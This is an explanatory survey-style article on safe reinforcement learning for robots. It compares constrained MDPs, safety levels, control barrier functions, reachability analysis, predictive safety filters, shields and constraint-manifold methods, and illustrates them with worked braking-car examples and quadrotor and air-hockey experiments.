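# Safe reinforcement learning compared: what each method must know in advance, what it guarantees, and whether it has run on real robots

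## What safe reinforcement learning is, and what a method can be told in advance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. It tries actions, observes what follows, receives a numerical score and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second requirement: the learner must keep away from harmful states while it learns, or at least after it has finished learning. This requirement matters most for robots, because a walking robot would not survive the ten thousand failures that a program can go through harmlessly in a video game.

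Methods differ in what an engineer must supply before the first trial. One needs a formula that defines danger, another a model of how the robot moves, and another a cautious controller that already works. These inputs largely determine what guarantee a method can offer and whether anyone would risk running it on a physical robot.

### The learning loop and the constrained problem

At each time step $t$, the robot is in a state $s_t$ (for an arm, its joint angles and velocities) and takes an action $a_t$ (its motor torques). The policy $\pi$ is the rule that picks an action in each state. The dynamics are the rule by which the state then changes to $s_{t+1}$, often with some randomness. The reward function $r(s,a)$ scores progress on the task. This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action but not on earlier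 ones. The learning algorithm changes $\pi$ to raise the expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

An engineer could build safety into the reward by subtracting points for collisions. How many points is hard to say. If the penalty is too small a crash is worth its price, and if it is too large the robot learns to stand still. The standard formulation therefore keeps the two apart. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a safety function $c(s,a)$, also called the cost function, which gives a number for how unsafe a moment is, and a budget $d$:

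$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem with any number of cost functions, each with its own budget. A policy is feasible only if it stays within every budget. A robot arm might have one budget for overloaded motors and another for contact with the table.

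The constraint applies to an expectation, so it limits the average over episodes, not what happens in each one. Suppose $c$ is 1 at each collision and 0 otherwise, there is no discounting, and the budget is 0.1 per episode (an episode is one attempt at the task). A policy satisfies the constraint if it collides once in every tenth episode, but also if it runs 99 episodes without a collision and collides ten times in the hundredth. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a process with a maximum temperature, noting that the CMDP gives a statistical guarantee over many episodes but does not prohibit any single violation.

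### Four things that may be unknown

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a survey spanning control theory and reinforcement learning, divides the problem into the robot's dynamics, the safety constraints and the task objective, which corresponds to the reward. Any of these may be partly or wholly unknown at the start. The survey writes each as a nominal part that the engineer knows plus a remainder that the learner must get from data. The dynamics, for example, are written $f = \bar f + \hat f$, where $\bar f$ is the known part and $\hat f$ is the remainder. The maker of a delivery robot may know its motors well but not how a parcel's mass is distributed.

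A fourth thing a method can be told in advance is the safe set, which contains the states from which the robot can still avoid every future violation. It is smaller than the set of states that break no rule now. For example, a car moving too fast to stop before a wall has not yet hit anything, but it is already outside the safe set.

Knowing the safety function is not enough to determine the safe set. Suppose the car is 1 m from a wall and driving towards it at 3 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 3 m/s². The safety function, which records contact with the wall, is still zero. But the car needs $v^2/2a = 9/6 = 1.5$ m to stop, so a crash is unavoidable. Even with the brakes fully on, it hits the wall after about 0.4 seconds at about 1.7 m/s. It had to start braking half a metre earlier. For this car, the safe set is every combination of distance $x$ and speed $v$ with $x > v^2/6$.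 This inequality can't be derived from the safety function alone, because the 6 is twice the car's maximum deceleration. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the stopping distance doubles to 3 m, so the safe set shrinks while the safety function stays the same.

*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) states the relation in general form. The practitioner specifies the unsafe states in advance, and these and the dynamics together uniquely determine the safe set and the irrecoverable states, which are not yet unsafe but are bound to become so. Full knowledge of two of the four items therefore determines a third in principle, but the computation is heavy for robots with many joints, and the dynamics are seldom fully known.

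In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), the engineer lists the violations, such as a robot striking itself or a car driving on the wrong side of the road. The engineer doesn't have to list the irrecoverable states, which would require knowing the dynamics. The paper assumes only that there is some number of steps $H^*$ within which every irrecoverable state leads to a violation, whatever the robot does. For a car, a planner must look ahead at most as long as the car takes to brake to a standstill, which is one second in the example above. A planner that has an accurate model and looks that far ahead can avoid irrecoverable states without anyone having listed them.

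Papers on safe reinforcement learning define "safe" and "viable" differently, so a robot that "never left the safe states" may have had a comfortable margin, or it may have been about to crash when the episode ended. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls a state "safe" if no failure has happened yet, and "viable" if some policy can avoid failure from there with high probability over a finite horizon. A robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but has not yet hit the ground is therefore safe but not viable. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) also uses "viable", but over an infinite horizon. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) uses "safe" to mean recoverable, so a car a kilometre from the curb is safe, while one doing 80 km/h a metre from it is irrecoverable.

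### What it can mean to know the safety function

A safety function can be known to different degrees. In the strongest case, an engineer has a formula or program that returns $c$ for any state, including states the robot has never visited. Examples are limits on joint angles and the distance to a wall on an accurate map. Gu and colleagues, following an earlier survey, call a constraint explicit if it has a closed-form expression that one can check numerically, and implicit if it has none, as with the probability of crashing at the next step. A list of failure states, as in Thomas and colleagues or Eisele and colleagues, also counts as a known safety function, though one with only two values. With a known safety function and even a rough model of the dynamics, the learner can check predicted trajectories for violations before the robot comes close to one.

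The ordinary CMDP loop gives a method less information, because the robot receives a reward and a cost only after it acts. It therefore learns the safety function only at the states it visits. A rover, for example, learns that a slope is too steep by driving onto it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) considers a rover that must explore an unknown map while staying where a safety feature of the terrain is above a threshold $h$. The rover gets noisy measurements of that feature, so even after visiting a state it knows the value only up to some statistical confidence.

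Often the learner receives only a label, "safe" or "unsafe", instead of a measurement. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, point out that human experts in particular tend to give feedback in this form. A label carries much less information than a measurement. As the car approaches the wall, a distance sensor reads 3 m, 2 m, 1 m, which gives warning of the collision, while the label stays "safe" until contact. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, recover some of the lost information by assuming that the probability of a "safe" label rises smoothly with a weighted sum of features of the state and action, as in logistic regression. The learner estimates the weights, but the engineer has to supply the features.

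The source of the safety labels also matters. In Bennett and colleagues' setting, an offline oracle, such as a human expert, labels pairs of states and actions, and the algorithm chooses its queries so that it needs few labels. An expert can label an action unsafe without the robot carrying it out. If labels come only from failures on the robot, each informative label requires a failure. Both kinds of feedback are mathematically a function with values 0 and 1, but learning from failures can break the robot.

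At the low end of the range, a method starts without a safety function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) addresses the case where nobody has defined the cost function or the threshold, so the learner must infer both from preferences.

### How strong the guarantee is

Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety, with level III the strictest. Level III has hard constraints, meaning that $c_k \le 0$ holds at every time step $k$. At level II, each constraint holds with at least a stated probability $p$. At level I, the method only encourages safety, either by penalizing violations in the objective or by limiting the expected total cost. The CMDP, the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning, limits expected total cost, so it is at level I. In their survey, methods that start with a model of the robot typically reach level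 II or III, while reinforcement learning methods that start without one typically stay at level I.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing the constraint. Besides the expected cumulative cost, two of them matter especially for robots. A joint chance constraint bounds the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in an episode of $H$ steps:

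$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\,s_h \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } h \le H\,\big] \le \xi .$$

An almost-sure instantaneous constraint is stricter and requires the limit to hold at every step with probability 1:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\,c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi\,\big] = 1 \quad\text{for every } h .$$

Readers need to know whether a safety probability applies to each step or to the whole episode. Brunke and colleagues define their level II for each time step. If a robot satisfies its constraint with probability 0.99 at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes a 1,000-step episode without a violation about 4 times in 100,000. A joint chance constraint at 0.99 covers the whole episode, so it requires at least 99 in 100 episodes to have no violation.

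An expected-cost constraint can imply a joint chance constraint, but the reverse does not hold in general. Let the cost be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, without discounting. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one violation cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a CMDP with a budget of 0.01 keeps that probability at or below 1%. However, a robot that enters the unsafe region in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps each time meets the joint constraint but has an expected cost of 0.5, fifty times the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable cost can make the expected-cost constraint imply the whole-horizon constraint without making the two equivalent. An engineer who uses the expected-cost formulation because it is easier can therefore exclude policies that meet the joint constraint.

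The almost-sure constraint seems the most suitable for a robot near people, but it usually lowers reward, as the survey by Wachi and colleagues notes, and in some settings it cannot be satisfied. If the random disturbances in the dynamics have no upper limit, one will eventually be too large for the robot to correct, which is why Eisele and colleagues define viability over a finite horizon. A hard guarantee on a real robot therefore requires a bound on the disturbances, supplied in advance. A loose bound makes the controller overly cautious, and Brunke and colleagues report that robust control, which plans for the worst disturbance within the bound, usually performs poorly.

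### When the guarantee applies, and where the learning happens

A constraint may apply throughout learning or only to the finished policy. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists, for each algorithm, whether theory guarantees safety during training, after convergence, or neither. Seven of the eight algorithms under the almost-sure limit with a fixed threshold have a guarantee during training. Under expected cumulative cost, only one of the online algorithms (those that learn while interacting with the environment) has this guarantee, and several of the best known have no formal safety guarantee at either stage. An engineer who picks a popular CMDP algorithm from a public library should therefore expect violations during training, even if the final policy is safe.

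A method can reduce failures during training without guaranteeing that none occur. Eisele and colleagues report at least two orders of magnitude fewer training failures than established methods on two simulated tasks, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-legged walker, but some failures remain. Offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from a fixed set of recorded data, is trivially safe during training because the learner does not operate a robot, though recording the data may have involved risk.

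Where a policy learns is a separate question from whether it learns safely. Learning on hardware means updating the policy from data that the physical robot gathers. Deployment on hardware means running a policy on the robot, and that policy may have finished learning in a simulator. The subtitle of *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions deployment and humanoid and aerial robots, but the word "deployment" alone does not show where the learning took place. Many experiments use no physical robot. Turchetta and colleagues' rover drives on digital terrain models, and Gu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most applications of reinforcement learning were simulations.

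A guarantee of safety during training matters less in a simulator, where a crash breaks nothing. Avoiding crashes there is only some evidence that the method would avoid them on a robot. Conversely, a policy that crashed many times in simulation may never crash on the robot. Simulated results carry over only as far as the simulator reproduces the robot's dynamics, and hence the safe set. For example, a car that learned to brake on a simulated dry floor will brake too late on a wet one.

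### Why the first action needs prior knowledge

No method can guarantee safety without prior knowledge, because the learner has no data before its first action. If nothing restricts the dynamics or the safety function, any action could be harmless or could destroy the robot, and the learner cannot rule out the second case. Even doing nothing can be unsafe, since a drone that cuts its motors falls.

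Turchetta and colleagues accordingly call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the robot starts in a safe place, and assume a set of starting states known to be safe. Even that is not enough. From a safe state the robot wants to move to a neighbouring one, and if the safety function can jump arbitrarily between neighbours, a measurement here implies nothing about there. They therefore assume that the function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $l(s')$ is a cautious lower estimate of the safety feature at a state $s'$ already classified as safe, then a new state $s$ satisfies the threshold whenever

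$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h .$$

With a lower estimate of 5, a threshold of 2 and $L = 1$ per metre, one measurement certifies everything within 3 metres. This guarantee holds only if the value can't drop faster than $L$. If the terrain can drop by 3 per metre, a point 2 metres away may have a value of −1, and the method will still certify it as safe and let the rover drive there. The rover must also be able to reach the new state and return from it through certified states, which the method checks using the known dynamics.

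A method can avoid this argument by giving up certification. The learner can then begin with random actions and discover dangers by encountering them, which requires less of the engineer but puts the robot at greater risk. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm starts with data from a random policy, and the survey by Wachi and colleagues lists it as safe only after convergence.

Methods that aim for more than this need a source of prior knowledge, and a paper that says "unknown" in its title or abstract usually still assumes that some things are known. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) treats the safety function and the measure of task performance as initially unknown, but takes the safety threshold and the probabilities of moving from state to state as given. It also assumes that the functions are regular and that the robot starts in a set of states where at least one action is certain to keep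 it safe. The table compares this method with the others described so far.

| Method | Dynamics | Safety function | Further prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues | Known, deterministic | Noisy measurements at visited states | Safe starting states; a smooth safety function |
| *Safe Stochastic Explorer* | Known probabilities | Unknown, with a known threshold | A starting set with a safe action always available; regularity |
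| Thomas and colleagues | Learned from data | Unsafe states listed by the engineer | Violations follow soon after an irrecoverable state |
| Eisele and colleagues | Learned from data | Failure states listed by the engineer | Initial data from the environment |
| Bennett and colleagues | Unknown | Yes-or-no answers from an oracle | A known safe action in every state |
| Wachi and colleagues (binary feedback) | Unknown | Noisy yes-or-no labels | Known features; smoothness; a conservative policy |

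The first two methods are given the dynamics but not the safety function, and the next two are given a list of failures but not the dynamics. The last two are given neither the dynamics nor the safety function, and instead assume that a suitable action or policy is available from the start. That assumption can be hard to satisfy. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto dispute the idea that every state has a known safe action with the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall, where not even a Formula 1 driver has a safe action. They instead assume a policy that keeps the change of state small at each step, such as driving a road vehicle at a low constant speed. This amounts to requiring that the car never reach 100 km/h near the wall.

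## Specifying the safety function and correcting unsafe actions

Control engineers usually handle the problem of the first action by supplying two of the four items, a safety function that a computer can evaluate at any state and at least a rough model of the dynamics. With both, they can put a safety filter between the learner and the motors. The filter checks each proposed action and changes any that would take the robot out of the safe set. The learner can therefore start with no information about the task or about which actions are dangerous.

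On many robots the safety function is easy to write. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) uses 21 inequalities for a seven-joint arm that plays air hockey. Fourteen keep the joints within their range, five keep the hand at the right height and inside the edges of the table, and two keep other parts of the arm off the table's surface. An engineer can get these limits from a data sheet and a tape measure. It is much harder to write down how to strike a puck so that it goes in, but a mistake there only means a missed shot. The engineer therefore specifies the limits, where mistakes are more serious, and leaves the robot to learn how to shoot.

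The dynamics model seems harder to supply than the safety function. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot's designer always knows something about its dynamics, and that approximate knowledge helps as long as the method allows for the error. They also describe the precautions used when earlier robots learned without a filter: a pilot stood ready to take over a helicopter, a car practised power slides on an empty test track, and an aerobatic quadrotor flew inside a net. These precautions work for a demonstration, but not for a robot that has to keep learning among people.

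*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees during both training and operation, which is level III in the scheme of Brunke and colleagues. Such methods need a conformant model, meaning one whose predictions cover everything the real robot might do. The model can be far simpler than the robot if its errors only add possible outcomes and never leave any out. Krasowski and colleagues consider provably safe learning inapplicable when no such model is available. They sort the methods by how they handle unsafe actions. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, often from a fallback controller. Action projection picks the safe action closest to the unsafe one. Action masking lets the learner choose only from safe actions.

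### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition that an action $u$ has to meet:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The simplest choice for $\alpha(h)$ is a constant gain times $h$. Deep inside the safe set, the right-hand side is a large negative number, so $h$ can fall quickly. At the edge it is zero, so $h$ cannot fall. A robot that starts inside the safe set and always meets the condition therefore stays inside it.

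For most robots the dynamics have the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, in which the action enters linearly. The condition is then linear in $u$ too, and the filter can solve a small optimisation problem at every control step:

$$\min_u \tfrac12 \lVert u - u_{\text{learner}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

This is a quadratic program, for which fast solvers exist. If the learner's action already meets the condition, the solution is that action. Otherwise, the solution is the nearest action that meets it, so the method is a form of action projection.

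For the braking car, let $d$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the maximum deceleration. The barrier function is the distance left over after an emergency stop, $h = d - v^2/(2a)$. Since $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = u$, its rate of change is $\dot h = -v - vu/a$. With $d = 3$ m, $v = 3$ m/s and $a = 3$ m/s², $h$ is $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$ m. At a gain of 1 the condition reads

$$-3 - u \ge -1.5, \quad\text{so}\quad u \le -1.5 \text{ m/s}^2 .$$

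If the learner's action is to accelerate, the filter replaces it with braking at half strength. If the action is to brake at 2 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged. At the same speed but 4.5 m from the wall, the limit is zero, so the car may coast. At 1.5 m, on the edge of the safe set, the limit is full braking.

Suppose the brakes manage only 2 m/s² while the formula still contains 3. From the starting point above, the car still avoids the wall, because the required braking starts at 1.5 m/s² and peaks at about 1.8 m/s², even if the learner stays exactly at the limit all the way in. If the car is one metre closer at the same speed, the formula gives $h = 2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ m, so the filter treats the state as safe and requires 2.5 m/s² of braking, which the car doesn't have. With the brakes fully on, the car needs $9/4 = 2.25$ m to stop and hits the wall at 1 m/s. A gain of 1 would have slowed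 the car before it reached that point, while a gain of 6 would have let it coast there at 3 m/s. A wrong model can therefore go unnoticed for a long time under a cautious gain, and a crash-free record with one gain is weak evidence that the model is right.

The guarantee is therefore hard for the model, but how well it holds on the robot depends on the model's accuracy. Guerrier and colleagues list this dependence as one of the two main limitations of barrier functions, and mention robust and adaptive versions that allow for some error. The other limitation is that somebody has to find $h$. The distance to the wall doesn't work for a car whose action is acceleration, because the distance changes at rate $-v$, which does not contain $u$. Once the car is too fast for its distance, no action satisfies the condition and the program has no solution.

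The results of published comparisons depend on which barrier the filter uses. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a barrier filter as a baseline on simulated tasks. On a cart that balances a pole, the learner averaged 44 violations with the filter and 74 without it. On a four-legged robot, it had about 17,500 with the filter and about 1,900 without it. The barriers were the raw limits themselves, such as the distance left to the end of the cart's track. Because the cart's action is a force, this repeats the mistake of using $h = d$ for the car. Cao and colleagues report that the filter's optimization program often had no solution near the boundary and that more tuning might have helped, so the results count more against these barriers than against barrier functions in general.

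### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis computes the barrier instead of asking the engineer to guess it. The engineer supplies a margin $l(x)$, which is positive where the robot breaks no rule and negative where it does, and dynamics $\dot x = f(x,u,w)$, where the disturbance $w$ stands for everything the model leaves out. The computation treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to keep the margin up and the disturbance does its worst to bring it down. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the robot will ever have from there:

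$$V(x) = \max_{\text{control}}\ \min_{\text{disturbance}}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ l\big(x(t)\big).$$

The safe set consists of the states with $V(x) \ge 0$. The solution also gives the best safe action at every state. The learner can take any action while $V(x) > 0$, but the filter must apply the best safe action on the boundary, where $V(x) = 0$.

For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall and the best control is full braking. The smallest distance the car reaches is then $d - v^2/(2a)$, so $V$ is the barrier function from above. If the disturbance can take away up to 1 m/s² of braking, the worst-case braking is 2 m/s² and $V = d - v^2/4$. The state 2 m from the wall at 3 m/s now has a value of $-0.25$ m, so the filter would have braked before the car got there. The engineer needs to know only a lower bound on the braking.

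Fisac and colleagues get this bound from data. They model the disturbance as a Gaussian process, which gives a mean and a standard deviation at each state. They then take an interval around the mean wide enough to contain the true value with probability $p$. For a single disturbance and $p = 0.95$, the interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean. This probability holds at each state separately, not for a whole flight.

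Recomputing the safe set after new measurements takes seconds or minutes, and a quadrotor can hit the floor in that time. Fisac and colleagues therefore add a second trigger. The robot continually computes the probability, given its latest measurements, that the disturbance still lies within the interval used to compute the current safe set. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over even when $V$ is well above zero. The strongest version of this check bounds the probability of staying safe forever, but it needs joint probabilities over many states, and numerical methods can handle only about 25 states at a time. A simpler version checks only the current state. It guarantees, with at least the stated confidence, that the safe action does not reduce $V$ at that moment. Fisac and colleagues present this version as a useful heuristic without a global guarantee.

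They tested the framework on two types of quadrotor, which learned to follow a vertical trajectory close to the ground. The safety analysis used two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, with a floor at 0 m and a ceiling at 2.8 m. A separate on-board controller kept the vehicle level, and a motion-capture system measured its position. To measure the effect of the motors, they placed the vehicle on a scale and recorded how much the reading dropped at each thrust command. In the first experiment, the vehicle began learning in mid-air with an untrained controller. In the second, it started from a conservative model and expanded its safe set as it collected data. In the third, they switched on a fan that the model did not account for, and the vehicle moved away from the disturbed region. Without the confidence check, the fan could drive the vehicle into the ground.

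The quadrotor learned a suitable controller without ever crashing. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, stresses that a simple point-mass model was enough for this. The quadrotor learned from scratch on real hardware under a safety filter, but the problem had only two state variables and one action, and the rest of the flight control was already solved.

### Filters that verify a backup trajectory

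A predictive safety filter checks whether the robot will still be able to stay safe after the next action, without computing the whole safe set. Krasowski and colleagues describe the general scheme, in which the filter predicts every state the robot could reach while it carries out the proposed action and then a planned sequence of further actions. The filter accepts the proposed action if all these states are safe and the prediction ends in a set of states where the robot can remain safely.

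Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a complete stop as that final state. At each control step, their filter takes one step of the motion the learner selects and adds a full braking manoeuvre. It then computes all the space the robot might occupy during this motion, given bounded disturbances and measurement errors, and all the space that people or other obstacles might occupy in the same interval. If the two never overlap, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the braking manoeuvre that the filter verified one step earlier. If the robot starts at rest, it follows by induction that it always has a verified manoeuvre in reserve.

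The car is again 3 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, with correct brakes and steps of 0.1 s. The learner proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². After one step, the car would have moved 0.305 m and reached 3.1 m/s, from which it needs 1.60 m to stop. The total is about 1.9 m, less than the 3 m available, so the predictive filter allows the action. If the car instead holds a constant 3 m/s, the filter doesn't intervene until about 1.8 m from the wall, when it applies full braking. The barrier filter with a gain of 1 starts to restrain the car at 4.5 m. The predictive filter therefore intervenes later and brakes harder, and Thumm and colleagues list sudden braking, high torques and time lost in restarting as side effects.

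These methods require a bound on the robot's disturbances, a bound on how obstacles can move, and a safe resting state that the robot can reach from anywhere. The last condition is easy to meet for an arm bolted to the floor but hard for a drone. The guarantee covers every step during and after learning, but it often doesn't rule out all collisions. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often weaken the specification to passive or legal safety, under which an unavoidable collision that someone else causes does not count against the robot.

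### Shields built from a discrete model

If the robot's states and actions are finite in number, or an engineer divides them into cells, a computer can work out the safe set exactly. It first removes every state that breaks a rule. Then it removes every state where all available actions might lead to a removed state, and repeats this step until there are none left to remove. The result is a shield, a table that lists, for each remaining state, the actions that are certain to keep the robot within the remaining states. Either the learner chooses only from the table, or it chooses freely and the shield replaces any action that is not in the table.

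A coarse version of the car example shows how the procedure works. The distance to the wall is a whole number of cells, and the speed is 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step the car changes its speed by at most 1, then moves at the new speed, and it crashes if the distance reaches zero. In the first pass the computer removes the state with distance 2 and speed 3, because the car hits the wall even if it brakes to speed 2. It also removes distance 1 at speeds 2 and 3. In the second pass it removes distance 3 at speed 3, because braking leads to distance 1 at speed 2, which was removed in the first pass. A third pass removes nothing, so at speed 3 the car must be at least 4 cells from the wall.

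The method doesn't require a barrier function, and it works just as well for rules with no natural measure of distance, such as "never enter the lift with the door closing". The guarantee is strict for the discrete model, but it applies to the robot only if the table of possible successors includes everything that can happen from anywhere in a cell. If the model gives only probabilities, the guarantee is also probabilistic, and the method may occasionally allow unsafe actions.

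### Acting on the constraint manifold

Liu and colleagues do without a separate correction. Their method, ATACOM, changes what the learner's actions mean, so that every action is safe by construction. For each constraint $k(s) \le 0$ they add a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$, which measures the room left, and write

$$c(s,\mu) = k(s) + \mu = 0 .$$

The pairs $(s,\mu)$ that satisfy this equation form a smooth surface, the constraint manifold. As long as the robot and its slack variables move along the surface, $\mu$ stays non-negative and the constraint holds. The learner therefore picks a direction within the tangent space, the flat space that touches the surface at the current point. The command for the robot has three parts:

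$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J_u^{\dagger}\psi \;-\; \lambda J_u^{\dagger} c \;+\; B_u u .$$

The first term cancels the drift $\psi$ that the robot's own dynamics would cause. The second pulls the state back if it has left the surface. In the third, the columns of $B_u$ span the tangent space and $u$ is the action the learner chose. The matrix $J_u$ describes how commands change the constraints, and $J_u^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse.

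In the simplest version, the slack variable obeys $\dot\mu = \beta\mu\,u_\mu$, so it can change only slowly when it is small. For a robot that moves on a line towards a wall, with speed as its action and $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the learner's action by $\mu/\sqrt{1+\mu^2}$, where $\mu$ is the distance to the wall. A full-speed action gives 71% of full speed at 1 m, 10% at 10 cm, and zero at the wall. In this one-dimensional case, the factor also slows the robot's retreat from the wall. In a simulated two-dimensional task, Liu and colleagues found that no setting led to a collision with the obstacle in training, but with a low $\beta$ of 0.3 and the linear slack rule, the robot did not always reach its target in time.

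The method needs known dynamics in which the action enters linearly, and constraint functions with continuous derivatives. The number of constraints at their limit at once cannot exceed the number of independent actions the robot has. Under these assumptions, Liu and colleagues prove that a robot starting on the manifold stays there, and that one starting nearby returns to it. If disturbances are bounded, the constraint violations are bounded too. But the proof also assumes that the motors can deliver an action that solves the equations, and they say that only careful design of the constraints can ensure this. For example, the engineer has to account for the room a car needs to brake when designing $k(s)$, as with a barrier function.

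A simulation with ten moving obstacles tested this condition. The obstacles followed fixed circles at up to half the robot's top speed. A hand-written controller used with the method always reached its target when given the obstacles' exact velocities, but succeeded in only 55% of episodes when the obstacles were treated as stationary. With obstacles up to one and a half times as fast as the robot, the success rate was 87% even with exact velocities, because sometimes no available action could avoid a collision.

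In the main experiment, a KUKA robot arm plays air hockey, and the learner commands the speed of each joint 50 times a second. Learning the shot from scratch on the table would have taken more than 100 hours, so the arm first learned in simulation. It scored in 87% of attempts there but only 12% on the real table, because small errors in tracking and in the motion of the puck ruin the aim. Liu and colleagues then let it continue learning on the robot for 3,000 episodes, about 24 hours, with a second arm putting the puck back each time. After 500 episodes it was worse than at the start, because its estimates of future reward came from the simulator and had to adjust to the real table. By the end it scored in 71% of attempts. A conventional planner scored in 30%, though its shots were faster, at 1.23 m/s against 0.97 m/s. Unlike the planner, the learner had compensated for uneven airflow that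 pushed the puck sideways on one side of the table.

The policy was evaluated every 500 episodes, with 100 shots each time, and the largest constraint violation in these evaluations was close to zero. That figure does not cover the exploratory shots between evaluations. In a simulation of the same task with a correct model, 0.1% of training episodes broke some constraint, mainly because 50 commands a second are too few for a method derived in continuous time. Models that overestimated the arm's top speed by 10 to 50% generally produced more violations than models that underestimated it, because the arm could not follow the commands meant to keep it safe. This robot is much harder to control than the 2017 quadrotor and has far more constraints, but most of the learning happened before the policy ran on the hardware.

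### Conservatism

A filter designed for the worst case also forbids much that is safe. If an engineer assumes a deceleration of 2 m/s² in the car's barrier to allow for wet floors, but the brakes actually deliver 3 m/s², the filter is too strict. At a speed of 3 m/s, it forbids every distance between 1.5 and 2.25 m, although the car could stop in time from all of them. Fisac and colleagues describe the same trade-off for the probability $p$. A $p$ close to 1 makes the disturbance interval so wide that the safe set may be empty. A low $p$ gives the learner more freedom, but makes later observations more likely to undermine the guarantee.

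Cao and colleagues tested in simulation how return and safety violations change with the margin at which their method hands over to a fallback controller. For a four-legged robot, a margin of zero gave an average return of 3,485 and one violation per run. A margin of 0.5 gave no violations and a return of 2,015, a loss of 42%, although that figure is imprecise because there were only five runs and their results varied widely. For a quadrotor, raising the margin from zero to 0.5 cut the average number of violations from one to zero and raised the return from 498 to 741. A wider margin therefore does not always reduce return, since a learner that avoids violations also collects better data. The zero-violation results that Cao and colleagues put forward for these two robots come from the margin of 0.5.

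One reply to the objection is to start with wide bounds and narrow them with data, as Fisac and colleagues did in their second quadrotor experiment. This removes only the caution that comes from ignorance. If gusts do vary, the bounds must stay wide enough to contain them. Another is to check more often. Thumm and colleagues let each of the learner's actions run for several control steps and repeat the verification at every step, which is less restrictive than approving or rejecting the whole action at the start.

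### Learners that lean on the filter

When a filter overrides an action, the learner may get no useful information about which proposed actions are better, because many different unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and the same outcome. This problem is worst in actor-critic methods, where one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the reward that will follow. Training shifts the actor's actions in the direction that raises this estimate. But if the filter switches abruptly to a fallback controller, a small shift in the proposed action changes neither the action taken nor its outcome.

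Cao and colleagues show the effect on a simulated cart-pole. The task is to balance the pole at the centre of the track, 0.1 m away or 0.2 m away, but the fallback controller always steers the cart to the centre. With the two off-centre targets, the filter intervened less and less often for about 20,000 steps. The decline then stopped just as the critic's errors rose sharply, and the robot remained safe but no longer improved.

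The simplest remedy is to subtract reward whenever the filter intervenes, but the evidence for it is mixed. In the benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues, on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that has to hold its position, the penalty improved training. (All the provably safe methods were safe there, and action replacement, the crudest of the three, did best on average over five learning algorithms.) Thumm and colleagues found that in a navigation task with obstacles, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on the number of interventions, while with a penalty of 0.1 the robot learned to put avoiding the filter above everything else, which ruined its performance. The results probably differ because of the tasks. Keeping a pendulum upright also avoids triggering the filter, whereas a robot that must pass close to obstacles to reach its goal can avoid the filter most easily by not heading for the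 goal.

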